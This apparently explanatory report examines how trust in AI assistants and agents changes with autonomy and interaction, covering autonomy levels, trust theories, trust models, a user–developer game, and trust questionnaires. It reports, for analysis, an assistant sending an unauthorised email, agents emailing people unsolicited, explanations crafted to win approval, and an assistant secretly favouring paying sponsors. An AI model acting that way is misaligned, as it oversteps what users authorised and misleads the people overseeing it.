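# How trust in AI systems changes as they become more autonomous and interactive, and how to test theories of it

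## What trust in an AI system is, and what autonomy and interaction add to it

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will do what they need, held when they cannot be sure it will and could be harmed if it does not. Engineers and psychologists studied this attitude for decades in pilots, plant operators and ships' crews, who work with automatic controls, before chatbots made it relevant to everyone else. Most people first used modern AI systems for advice, which they could accept or ignore. They now also give these systems tasks and access to their mail, files and accounts, and hold long conversations with them.

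Suppose a manager has to tell a colleague that his sales figures are wrong. In March she asks an AI assistant for help, and it drafts an email. She reads the draft, softens a sentence and sends it herself. By April she has connected the assistant to her mail account. She asks for help with a similar message, and the assistant writes the email and sends it, which she had not asked it to do. The wording may be as good as it was in March, so the problem is something other than the wording, and identifying it requires a few more terms than "trust".

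### The basic terms

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party is willing because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. They were writing about managers and employees. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system.

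Lee and See preferred to call trust an attitude because several steps lie between what people believe and what they do. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, is accepting a system's output or letting it act. The manager relied on the assistant in March when she sent its draft. She could have done so without trusting it, for instance because she had no time to write her own. Mayer and colleagues likewise argue that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, because the threat of punishment removes the risk that would require trust. By that reasoning, letting an assistant edit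 a document reveals little about a user's trust in the assistant if she can undo the edits.

Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves trust, whatever the user believes. Calibration is how closely the user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The corresponding errors in reliance are overreliance, which means accepting wrong output or actions, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

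A single level of trust for a whole system is usually too coarse. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function, or tracks changes in the system from moment to moment. The manager's trust may be accurate about the assistant's prose but badly wrong about its timing. Mayer and colleagues give the human example of a technically gifted employee whom people may trust with analysis but not with the first contact with an important customer.

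Delegation is handing over a task together with some authority over how to do it. In March the manager delegated the drafting. By April she had also made it possible for the assistant to send mail, but she had not necessarily authorized it to do so. Connecting an account takes a click or two, and the user may never have considered the difference between enabling the assistant to send mail and authorizing it to.

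Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trusting someone means counting on their motives or commitments, and a machine has neither. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, set out this objection but keep the word "trust", because users often experience the relationship as one of trust and because trust in a system can derive from trust in the people who built and tested it. They distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. The objection is still useful because it directs attention to the developer. If a secretary had sent the April email, the manager would ask the secretary why, but with an assistant, much of the answer lies in a default that a company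 chose.

To predict when trust will rise or fall, researchers need a trust framework as well as a definition. A trust framework is a theory of what trust consists of, what causes it and what it leads people to do.

### How an agent works

In this report, an agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email or code execution, to carry out multi-step tasks. Lee and See's older definition uses the word more broadly, to include people. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the language model chooses each step based on the result of the last, from workflows, in which programmers fix the steps in advance. An agent is often just a model using tools in a loop.

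Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent first plans to transcribe each photo, find the amount and the vendor, choose a category and submit the claim, and then it acts. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the cap and perhaps other rules. It can pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the answer is yes, it adds the policy to its plan and continues. The agent repeats this loop of planning, acting, reading the result and adjusting until the task is complete or a person has to step in.

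Anthropic lists four components that together determine how an agent behaves: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. In the manager's case, the tools may be the only component that changed between March and April. Without the mail connection, the assistant could only write, so everything she had learned about it by April came from its drafts.

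### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's approval or involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides it into five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. The paper runs one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels, keeping the model, tools and environment the same.

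| Level | User's role | What the user does | The research report at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | The user searches and chooses the data; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, leaves it the reading and keeps the data analysis |
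| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over | The agent leads, asks which literature to explore further and revises its plan when the user objects |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent chooses the datasets, asks for a password when it meets a login screen and asks the user to confirm a report format |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report, with analysis and figures, from the original request |

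Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, since the agent asks for the user's input in both. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools available. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency.

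One product can operate at several levels at once. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each kind of action (always allow, needs approval, block), so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. It asks through an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The manager in the example believed she was at level 1 or 2, but for one email the assistant behaved as if she were at level 5.

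Approval prompts are an easy remedy for that when the task is a single email. But a task with dozens of actions produces dozens of prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune them out. In Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic instead shows users the whole plan for review and approval before anything happens. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. Users who approve an action without thinking about it are still relying on the system, even though they are nominally in control.

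### What changes when a system acts

A bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it, but a bad action can do harm as soon as the system takes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists sending an email and deleting a file as actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. It therefore favours reversible actions. For example, an assistant asked to clear out old promotional mail should offer to archive the messages instead of deleting them.

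An AI system's actions can also affect people who never chose to use it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recalls that AI Village, an experiment with AI agents, infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you emails. In another experiment, an agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own ordering mistakes. Willison argues that such experiments need a human to check outgoing actions that affect other people. Like the suppliers, the manager's colleague bears part of the risk of someone else's trust in an AI system and had no say in it.

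The user of a more autonomous system also sees less of its work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one software patch in two settings. In the first, a developer reads the patch before accepting it and may catch a mistake. In the second, the agent commits the same patch without review, and a subtle error may stay hidden until the program fails in use, so the developer needs to know more about the agent beforehand. The problem grows over a long task because an early mistake can affect every later step. Lee and See observed that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it is when an agent works alone for an hour. The user then also lacks the evidence that would correct misplaced trust.

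When an assistant acts rather than drafts, the user must ask whether she authorised the action as well as whether it was done well. The April email may have been faultless even though the assistant had no authority to send it, and an agent with full authority to pay an invoice may pay the wrong amount. In a case much like the manager's, OpenAI's 2025 text allows an assistant to advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer but forbids it to message the peer on its own initiative. More generally, OpenAI required an agreed "scope of autonomy" covering which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. For a business trip to London, the scope might include the dates, the travel account and a $4,000 budget. The assistant had to stay within the scope even when stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest.

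Appropriate reliance is harder to define when a system acts, because "right" then has to mean both correct and authorised. A test that scores only the quality of the result will count the April email as a success, even though it was unauthorised.

No one can write down every boundary in advance. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that models taking more consequential actions must use good judgment where instructions give no explicit answer, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The more a system has to infer what its user would have authorised, the more the user is trusting that inference as well as the system's skill.

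### What conversation, memory and initiative add

Interactivity is how far a system converses, adapts to the user and takes the initiative. It need not rise with autonomy. A chatbot with no tools can be highly interactive even though it can't act outside the conversation. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme, the richest back-and-forth comes at level 2, while an agent at level 5 may work for hours without communicating with anyone.

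Conversation lets a user question an answer, object to it, or supply a missing fact, which can help her calibrate her trust. It also gives her impressions that have little to do with competence. Gabriel and colleagues warn that human-like features may lead users to feel familiarity and friendliness, and then to assume that an assistant shares their interests. A pleasant manner is poor evidence about whether an assistant will send an email without being asked. A less obvious hazard, mentioned in OpenAI's 2025 text, is that the system may drop part of a conversation that has grown too long, and the user may not know which parts it can still process.

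An assistant with memory can retain the manager's preferences, so it needs fewer instructions, and she may reasonably expect it to suit her better over time. But it can also start to treat a stored preference as a standing permission. If she once told it to "just send it", it might still treat those words as evidence of what she wants in April, long after she had forgotten them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec includes guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. The information the assistant retains about her is also information she has disclosed, and Gabriel and colleagues count excessive disclosure among the harms of undue trust.

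Initiative means that the system starts something the user did not request. It can be harmless, as when a level 1 agent suggests a search query and nothing happens until the user accepts. The April email combined initiative with the power to act. An update can create this combination without the user noticing, so the user's trust is still based on a version that could only talk. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate a newer one that can now make a payment or place a phone call for them.

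### Too much trust and too little

Accidents with older automation show the harm that too much trust can do. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320, who trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. Both crews were present and able to intervene. Gabriel and colleagues see particular danger when users delegate something they do not understand to an assistant, such as their finances, because they may not know enough to challenge its recommendations.

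The harm from too little trust is less dramatic and easy to overlook. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. With agents, the loss is often time spent on supervision. A user who checks each of forty steps may spend as long as the task would have taken by hand, and Anthropic notes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

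## Theories and models of how trust changes

Most theories of trust in machines started as theories of trust between people. Psychologists had studied how couples and colleagues come to trust each other, and researchers in industrial automation then asked whether operators come to trust a pump controller in the same way. The theories disagree about what makes trust rise and fall, and about what the user is trusting. Most were developed for single-purpose machines, so they need some adjustment to fit an agent that does tasks as different as writing email and paying invoices.

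### Stages of trust

Bonnie Muir, who studied operators of automated plants in the 1980s and 1990s, proposed that trust in a machine grows in three stages. It rests first on predictability, the user's ability to anticipate what the machine will do, and then on dependability, a judgement that the machine behaves consistently. Finally it becomes faith, a general judgement that the user can rely on the machine. Lee and See explain that an earlier theory of romantic relationships had the same three stages in the same order. The manager in the email example would first learn to guess the tone of the next draft, then come to see the assistant as a dependable writer, and eventually give it a kind of message it had never handled.

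Muir and Neville Moray tested the idea in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), with two experiments in which people supervised a simulated plant. They found roughly the reverse order, with faith important early on, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it run, which gave them grounds for faith before they had any basis for predicting its behavior.

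The reversed order has not held up well either. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, reported that the team's own recent work had failed to replicate the 1996 finding and said more attempts were needed.

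Some of Muir and Moray's other 1996 results matter more for AI agents than the order of the stages. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Apart from that, trust changed little with experience. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

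The idea that trust develops in stages makes most sense for a machine that repeats one task, such as a pump. A general-purpose agent may be given a new kind of task every day, and its user then has to extrapolate from its work on other tasks or take the result on faith. An update can also change the agent's behaviour after the user has learned to predict it. Muir's three kinds of judgement still apply to such an agent, but there is little reason to expect users to form them in a fixed order.

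### The evidence behind a user's trust

Lee and See replaced the stages with three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done in the past, including how reliably it achieves the user's goals.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it as they intended.

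Performance, process and purpose correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues had identified as grounds for trusting a person. A user can start from any of the three and infer the others. Someone who watches an automatic controller for a week may guess how it works, and from that what its designers wanted. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several grounds than when it rests on one. Conflict between the grounds also weakens trust. The manager thought her assistant's purpose was to help her write. When it sent the April email, it wrote as well as ever, but sending the email contradicted that purpose.

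Lee and See argue that people sometimes decide how much to trust a system by reasoning about this information, but also rely on categories, reputation and, above all, feelings. In their view, feelings affect reasoning more than the reverse. They cite an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms made people slower to respond. Gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the alarms were no better.

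All three kinds of information are harder to obtain or rely on with a general-purpose agent. A user often cannot tell whether the agent did a task well, especially if she delegated it because she lacked the expertise. Knowing the designers' purpose helps little, because they meant the agent for almost any task. The agent can provide plenty of information about its process in fluent prose, but that information may be unreliable.

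*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes explanations that improve a supervisor's understanding from those that serve only to win approval. Suppose a programming agent reports that two edits to the same code clashed and that it kept the newer one. The user cannot tell from this report alone whether it is accurate or just meant to head off further questions. If the agent adds that the older edit referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the user can check. The agent could have invented that reason, but a check could expose the invention, and without a reason the user would have nothing to check. Lumbroso supports the argument with a few episodes from one practitioner's work, which are illustrations rather than controlled evidence. The argument still suggests a useful amendment to Lee and See's theory, which is that an agent's account of its process is good evidence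 only to the extent that someone can test it.

### Trust before and during use

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation, published between 2002 and 2013, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the context, such as the task and its risks. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Learned trust has an initial part, which the person brings to the first encounter, and a dynamic part, which changes during use.

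The manager may be trusting by temperament. She may also trust the assistant less in a week when a mistake would reach the board, and more after a month of good drafts. A researcher who measured her trust only once could not separate these influences.

The situational layer is awkward to apply to a general-purpose agent. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults to study whether people's trust depends on the technology's domain. Its examples of everyday automation include cameras that detect the type of scene, banks that pay bills automatically and cars that help with parallel parking. These are separate products, so the user can easily form a separate opinion of each. A general-purpose agent may move from a low-risk domain to a high-risk one within a single task, while its name, voice and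 interface stay the same. The user's situational trust would then have to change between steps, with little on the screen to prompt this.

In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation unexpectedly detected more of its failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%). Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to a machine's actual capability. They also note that disposition to trust matters most in ambiguous situations and less as a relationship develops. If so, frequent updates could keep disposition important for longer with agents than with older machines.

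The three layers rule out very little. Almost any change in trust fits into one of them, and the framework does not specify how much each contributes. *The Architecture of Trust* (Ahmad, 2025) adds these quantities with a mathematical model that simulates the three layers for people working with robots. For research on agents, the layers are most useful as a checklist, because a study that ignores disposition and situation may mistake a difference between people or tasks for a change in trust over time.

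### Trust in the developer

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish competence trust from alignment trust. A user can place either type in the assistant or in its developer, which makes four beliefs, and she can be right about some and wrong about others. She may believe that the assistant can find a good flight and that it is trying to serve her interests. She may also believe that the developer can keep her data safe and that it wants to put her interests ahead of its own.

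Gabriel and colleagues give two examples of alignment trust going wrong. In the first, a medical assistant whose training included Reddit posts by non-experts might give convincing but unsafe advice. The developer did not want that result, so the fault lies in the assistant. In the second, a user regards her assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

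The holiday example shows a gap in theories that base trust on performance. The flight leaves on time and the hotel is pleasant, so the user counts the trip as a success. After ten such trips, she would have more confidence in the assistant but would have learned nothing about the payments. To judge the developer's motives, she needs other information, such as how the company earns money and who has examined its systems. Gabriel and colleagues add that the more evidence a user has, the less she needs to trust. A developer that publishes test results that can be checked therefore reduces the need to trust its claims.

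Of the theories described here, this one fits general-purpose agents best, because it was written for them. But it does not specify how quickly either type of trust changes, or whether users distinguish between the two. Researchers could test whether they do by showing people a booking that an agent made competently but that favours a sponsor, then asking them to rate the agent's ability and motives separately. If the two ratings always moved together, the distinction would help decide what users ought to believe but would not describe how their trust works.

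Even four beliefs may be too few when several agents work in sequence. V and colleagues describe a software project in which one agent plans, a second writes the requirements, a third designs the program, and others code, review and test it. A developer who approved the design without rereading it line by line still relies on the agent that wrote it when using the code another agent produced from it. An assumption that was harmless while the agents were discussing the design can cause failures once the code depends on it. Theories of trust between one user and one machine do not account for this indirect reliance. V and colleagues provide terms for describing it, but they have not yet tested their framework on data.

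### Time-series models

To predict how far trust will move, researchers have to write the theories as equations. John Lee and Neville Moray fitted an early one in 1992, to ratings from people who ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, reproduce it. With the terms grouped, it reads:

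Trust(t) = φ₁ × Trust(t−1) + A₁ × [Performance(t) + φ₂ × Performance(t−1)] + A₂ × [Fault(t) + φ₃ × Fault(t−1)] + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it. The number φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over, A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ carry over the effects of the previous trial's performance and faults. The last term, a(t), is random variation. Because trust carries over, two people who see the same result in the current trial can trust the system differently if their earlier experiences differed.

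Dekarske and colleagues tested how much the history matters. Eighty people each completed 63 trials of a computer game, searching a hidden grid for odd-looking circles while an automated searcher did the same. Depending on its colour, the searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. This capability changed within each block of 21 trials for one group and stayed the same within each block for the other. After each trial, the players rated their trust in the searcher, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

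In the group that saw capability vary within a block, a model that used only the searcher's current capability had a typical prediction error of 0.097. Adding information from earlier trials cut the error to 0.067. In the group with constant capability, it cut the error from 0.062 to 0.048. The gain largely disappeared when the researchers applied a model fitted to one group to the other. The error was barely lower than the simple model's in the varying-capability group (0.094 against 0.097) and slightly higher in the constant-capability group (0.067 against 0.062). Information from earlier trials therefore helps to predict trust, but the weights that fit one sequence of experiences may not fit another.

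People also differ a good deal. Individual ratings in this experiment were sometimes erratic, and capability alone accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in them. Dekarske and colleagues review other studies that group people by how their trust changes over time. One scheme has "Bayesian decision makers", who update steadily on the evidence, "oscillators", whose trust swings up and down, and "disbelievers". Averaging across the three groups could produce a smooth curve that doesn't describe any of them.

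These equations need a score for every trial and a record of every fault. An agent's task may run for an hour and end without a score, and the user may never learn that something went wrong. A model of trust in agents therefore has to separate the failures that happen from those the user notices.

### A worked example

A simple model shows why it matters whether users notice failures. Let T be a user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. After each success, T rises by a(1−T), a fixed fraction of the gap between the user's current trust and complete trust. After each failure that she notices, T falls by bT, a fixed fraction of her current trust. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, a failure she notices moves trust more than a success does whenever T is above 0.2. These values are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

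Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time and the user notices every failure. Trust settles, on average, where the expected rise equals the expected fall:

0.95 × 0.1 × (1−T) = 0.05 × 0.4 × T

The solution is T = 0.095/0.115, or about 0.83. Trust keeps moving around that average. One failure lowers it from 0.83 to about 0.50, and recovery takes roughly ten successes in a row.

Now suppose she notices only one failure in five and mistakes the other four for successes. The agent appears to her to succeed 99% of the time, and the same calculation gives T = 0.099/0.103, or about 0.96, even though the agent is no better than before.

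This effect can lead users to trust a less reliable agent more than a more reliable one. Trust settles at about 0.86 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time but whose user notices only one failure in five. It settles at 0.83 for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and whose user notices every failure. A designer could therefore raise trust by making mistakes harder to see.

A user who trusts an agent may also check its work less closely. Suppose she notices a share 1−T of its failures, so that at T = 0.8 she notices one in five. With the same values of a and b, trust is then expected to rise from any level below 1, provided the agent fails less than a quarter of the time. Even if the agent gets one task in five wrong, her trust tends to rise towards 1, because the more she trusts it, the fewer she notices of the failures that would lower her trust.

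The model leaves out a great deal. It treats a typo and a deleted folder as equal failures, has one level of trust for every kind of task, and bases trust only on what Lee and See call performance. It is useful because it makes the worry about unnoticed mistakes measurable. A researcher who records how often users notice failures can test whether users' trust follows the agent's actual success rate or the rate they perceive.

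### When a check is worth making

Less checking is not always a mistake, since checking takes time. A check pays, on average, when

(chance of an error) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss that catching it prevents) > (cost of the check).

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $1,000 invoice. There is a 2% chance that the payment is wrong and the money unrecoverable, and comparing the invoice with the original order would catch nine in ten such errors. The check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $18 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than $18 worth of the user's time. For a $30 invoice, the check saves only 54 cents on average, and a sensible user would skip it.

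The user acts on her own estimate of the chance of an error. If she thinks it is one in a thousand when it is really one in fifty, she will value the check on the $1,000 invoice at 90 cents and skip it. Overtrust causes losses by leading her to skip checks like this one. But a user with well-calibrated trust may check just as rarely if the agent is reliable enough or the stakes are low enough, so how often a user checks does not by itself show whether she trusts the agent too much.

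Greater autonomy can increase the possible loss and make checks slower and less likely to catch an error. A check made after an irreversible action can only prevent later mistakes. An approval prompt is a useful check only if the user can understand what she is approving. Lumbroso observes that several programming agents still ask people to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in the time available. Such a check has almost no chance of catching an error, so it may not be worth even the few seconds it takes.

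### A game between users and developers

The rule treats the chance of an error as fixed, but developers can spend more or less on making a system safe, and how much they spend may depend on whether anyone checks. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when people copy those who do well. The players are users and developers, who interact over several rounds. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs extra to make, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. A user decides whether to adopt the system and how often to pay to check it.

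Trust in this model means checking less. Users have five strategies, and the table gives the average payoffs per round when each meets a safe or an unsafe developer. The payoffs follow from the paper's formulas, using one set of values from its simulations. Adopting a safe system gives the user and the developer 4 each, and an unsafe system gives the user −0.8. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and each check lowers the user's by 0.5. The penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1, and the game lasts ten rounds.

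| User's strategy | Safe developer: user / developer | Unsafe developer: user / developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 / 3.5 | −0.8 / 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 / −0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Check every round, and adopt only if the developer was safe last time | 3.5 / 3.5 | −0.58 / 0.39 |
| Do the same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.76 / 3.5 | −0.58 / 0.39 |
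| Check every round, but after three unsafe rounds stop adopting and check only a quarter of the time | 3.5 / 3.5 | −0.32 / 0.39 |

A developer earns more from an unsafe system (3.9) than from a safe one (3.5) when users never check. When users do check, an unsafe developer loses them after one round and earns only 0.39. If all users either never check or follow one of the three checking strategies, these payoffs imply that unsafe development becomes more profitable than safe development once about 89% of users never check. A minority of vigilant users can therefore protect everyone else. But when developers are safe, each vigilant user would get a higher payoff by no longer checking, and if enough of them stop, the protection disappears.

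Over the long run, Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable:

- Users adopt widely and developers are safe. This is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making it safe.
- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable when unsafe systems leave users worse off than no system at all.
- Users adopt widely although developers are unsafe. This is stable when unsafe systems still do users some good and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

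More than one of these can be stable for the same penalty and costs, so which one a population reaches can depend on where it starts. Strategies in which users adjust their checking based on experience do not change the list, but they affect the outcome.

The results of the simulations depended heavily on the cost of checking. With the penalty at 0.1, well below the 0.5 cost of safety, low-cost checks still kept developers building safely. When a check cost 0.5, the population went through cycles in which users checked less, developers cut corners, and users then checked more again. When it cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. In a separate simulation, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe development survived higher checking costs there because some users kept trying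 strategies that included checking.

The model has limits as a theory of trust. Because it equates trust with reduced monitoring, a user who stops checking because she is tired counts as trusting, although her attitude may not have changed. A check in the model always reveals an unsafe developer, whereas a real check can miss the problem. The users are all alike, and the model leaves out both an agent's autonomy and its manner of conversation. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge the uniform population and the absence of regulators as players. Unlike the psychological theories, however, their model allows trustworthiness to respond to trust. In the worked example above, the agent kept its 95% success rate however little the user checked, but in the game, a developer who noticed that nobody was checking would have a reason to let that rate fall.

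### Five predictions

Five predictions follow from these theories, and researchers can test all of them on agents. Some are more contested than others.

Nearly every theory here implies that trust grows with success and falls with failure. According to a review that Gabriel and colleagues cite, trust in robots tends to start low and rise with use, while trust in virtual assistants and in AI embedded in other products tends to start high and fall. The decline is consistent with this prediction if early users expected too much and then encountered failures. To test the prediction, researchers need to know which successes and failures each user noticed.

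The theories don't specify how far trust spreads from one task to another. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators who distrusted one function of a component also distrusted its other functions, but their distrust did not spread to a separate component. A general-purpose agent looks to its user like a single component, which suggests that her trust will spread across all the tasks it does. If it does, a user who gets good drafts from the agent for a month will become too confident in how it handles invoices.

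The prediction about autonomy follows from defining trust in terms of vulnerability. Users of a more autonomous system have more at stake and see less of its work, so the same record of success should support less trust, unless they can still intervene or undo what the system does. However, Gabriel and colleagues cite research in which people saw more autonomous systems as more competent and tended to trust them more. They caution that most studies of this kind took place in controlled settings.

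Lee and See believe that feelings strongly shape trust. If they are right, a friendly manner should raise trust in a system even when the system is no better at its job. Gabriel and colleagues report that socially warm behaviour can compensate for low reliability. A fair test has to compare equally competent systems, since a system that converses well may also be better at finding out what the user wants.

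In the game, higher trust leads to less checking by definition. To test whether this also holds in practice, researchers must measure trust separately from checking and compare users who face similar stakes and need similar effort to check.

| Prediction | Main basis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust accumulates with success and falls with failure | Performance, in Lee and See; the time-series models | The same users' trust stays flat through a long run of successes, or does not fall after failures they noticed |
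| Trust attaches to the system as a whole | The spread of distrust within a component, in Muir and Moray | After an agent fails at one kind of task, users trust it less for that task and just as much for others |
| More autonomy lowers trust unless the user keeps control | Vulnerability, in the definition of trust | Users trust an equally competent but more autonomous agent as much or more when they cannot intervene, or restoring their control makes no difference |
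| Social cues raise trust regardless of competence | Feeling, in Lee and See; alignment trust, in Gabriel and colleagues | A friendlier version of an equally competent system earns no more trust, or its advantage disappears once users see how often it is wrong |
| Higher trust means less checking | The worked example with falling vigilance; assumed by definition in Bashir and colleagues | With stakes and checking costs equal, users who report more trust check as often as those who report less, or more often |

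## How trust and reliance are measured

To test any of the five predictions, a researcher has to measure what users think of a system separately from what they do with it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Self-reports are the most common, and *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires suit trust because it is an attitude, but researchers have to record what users do to find out whether they accepted a wrong answer or let an agent send an email.

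### How researchers build a questionnaire

The simplest questionnaire has one question, such as "Do you trust this assistant?" In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) accept that one question may be enough if it names the task. But a general-purpose agent does too many tasks for one question to name, and any single answer varies a good deal by chance. Most researchers who develop a scale therefore write several statements, called items, and average people's ratings of them.

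The Trust-In-LLMs Index is a good example of the procedure. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) built it to measure trust in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and describe it in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*. They started from a theory that trust between colleagues has a cognitive part, a judgement of competence and reliability, and an affective part, an emotional bond. They wrote four items for each part and tried them out on GPT-4, prompting it to answer 800 times as various Americans. Then 1,000 real US respondents rated the items from 1 to 5.

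De Duro and colleagues worked out the structure of the scale from the answers of the 521 respondents who had ever used an LLM. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of these users' answers to find groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group, or factor, may reflect one underlying attitude. They found two groups, which they named "closeness" and "reliance", and kept three items in each after dropping two that overlapped with both. A confirmatory factor analysis on the other half of the users showed that the same grouping fitted their answers well. Ratings were also consistent within each group. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance.

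Consistent answers do not prove that the items measure trust, so researchers also compare the scores with other measures that should correlate with trust. De Duro and colleagues compared them with personality, mental flexibility and signs of distress, and found small correlations in the directions they expected. They did not compare the scores with behaviour, or even with what people said they would do.

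Some of the items are also questionable. Agreeing with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" raises a person's trust score, although someone who always has the last word is keeping control. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the first half of the sentence. Another item is about investing time in writing better prompts, which may reflect heavy use more than trust. This item also makes it too easy to pass one of their validity checks, which is whether LLM users score higher than non-users. Users averaged 14.6 and non-users 7.4 on a scale from 6 to 30, but people who have never written a prompt can hardly claim to spend time improving their prompts.

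The two factors are also hard to tell apart. Their correlation in the confirmatory analysis was 0.94, although De Duro and colleagues had earlier given a correlation below 0.85 as the reason for keeping two factors. The factor they call "reliance" consists of opinions, so it measures trust in the sense used here.

### The Trust in Automation Scale

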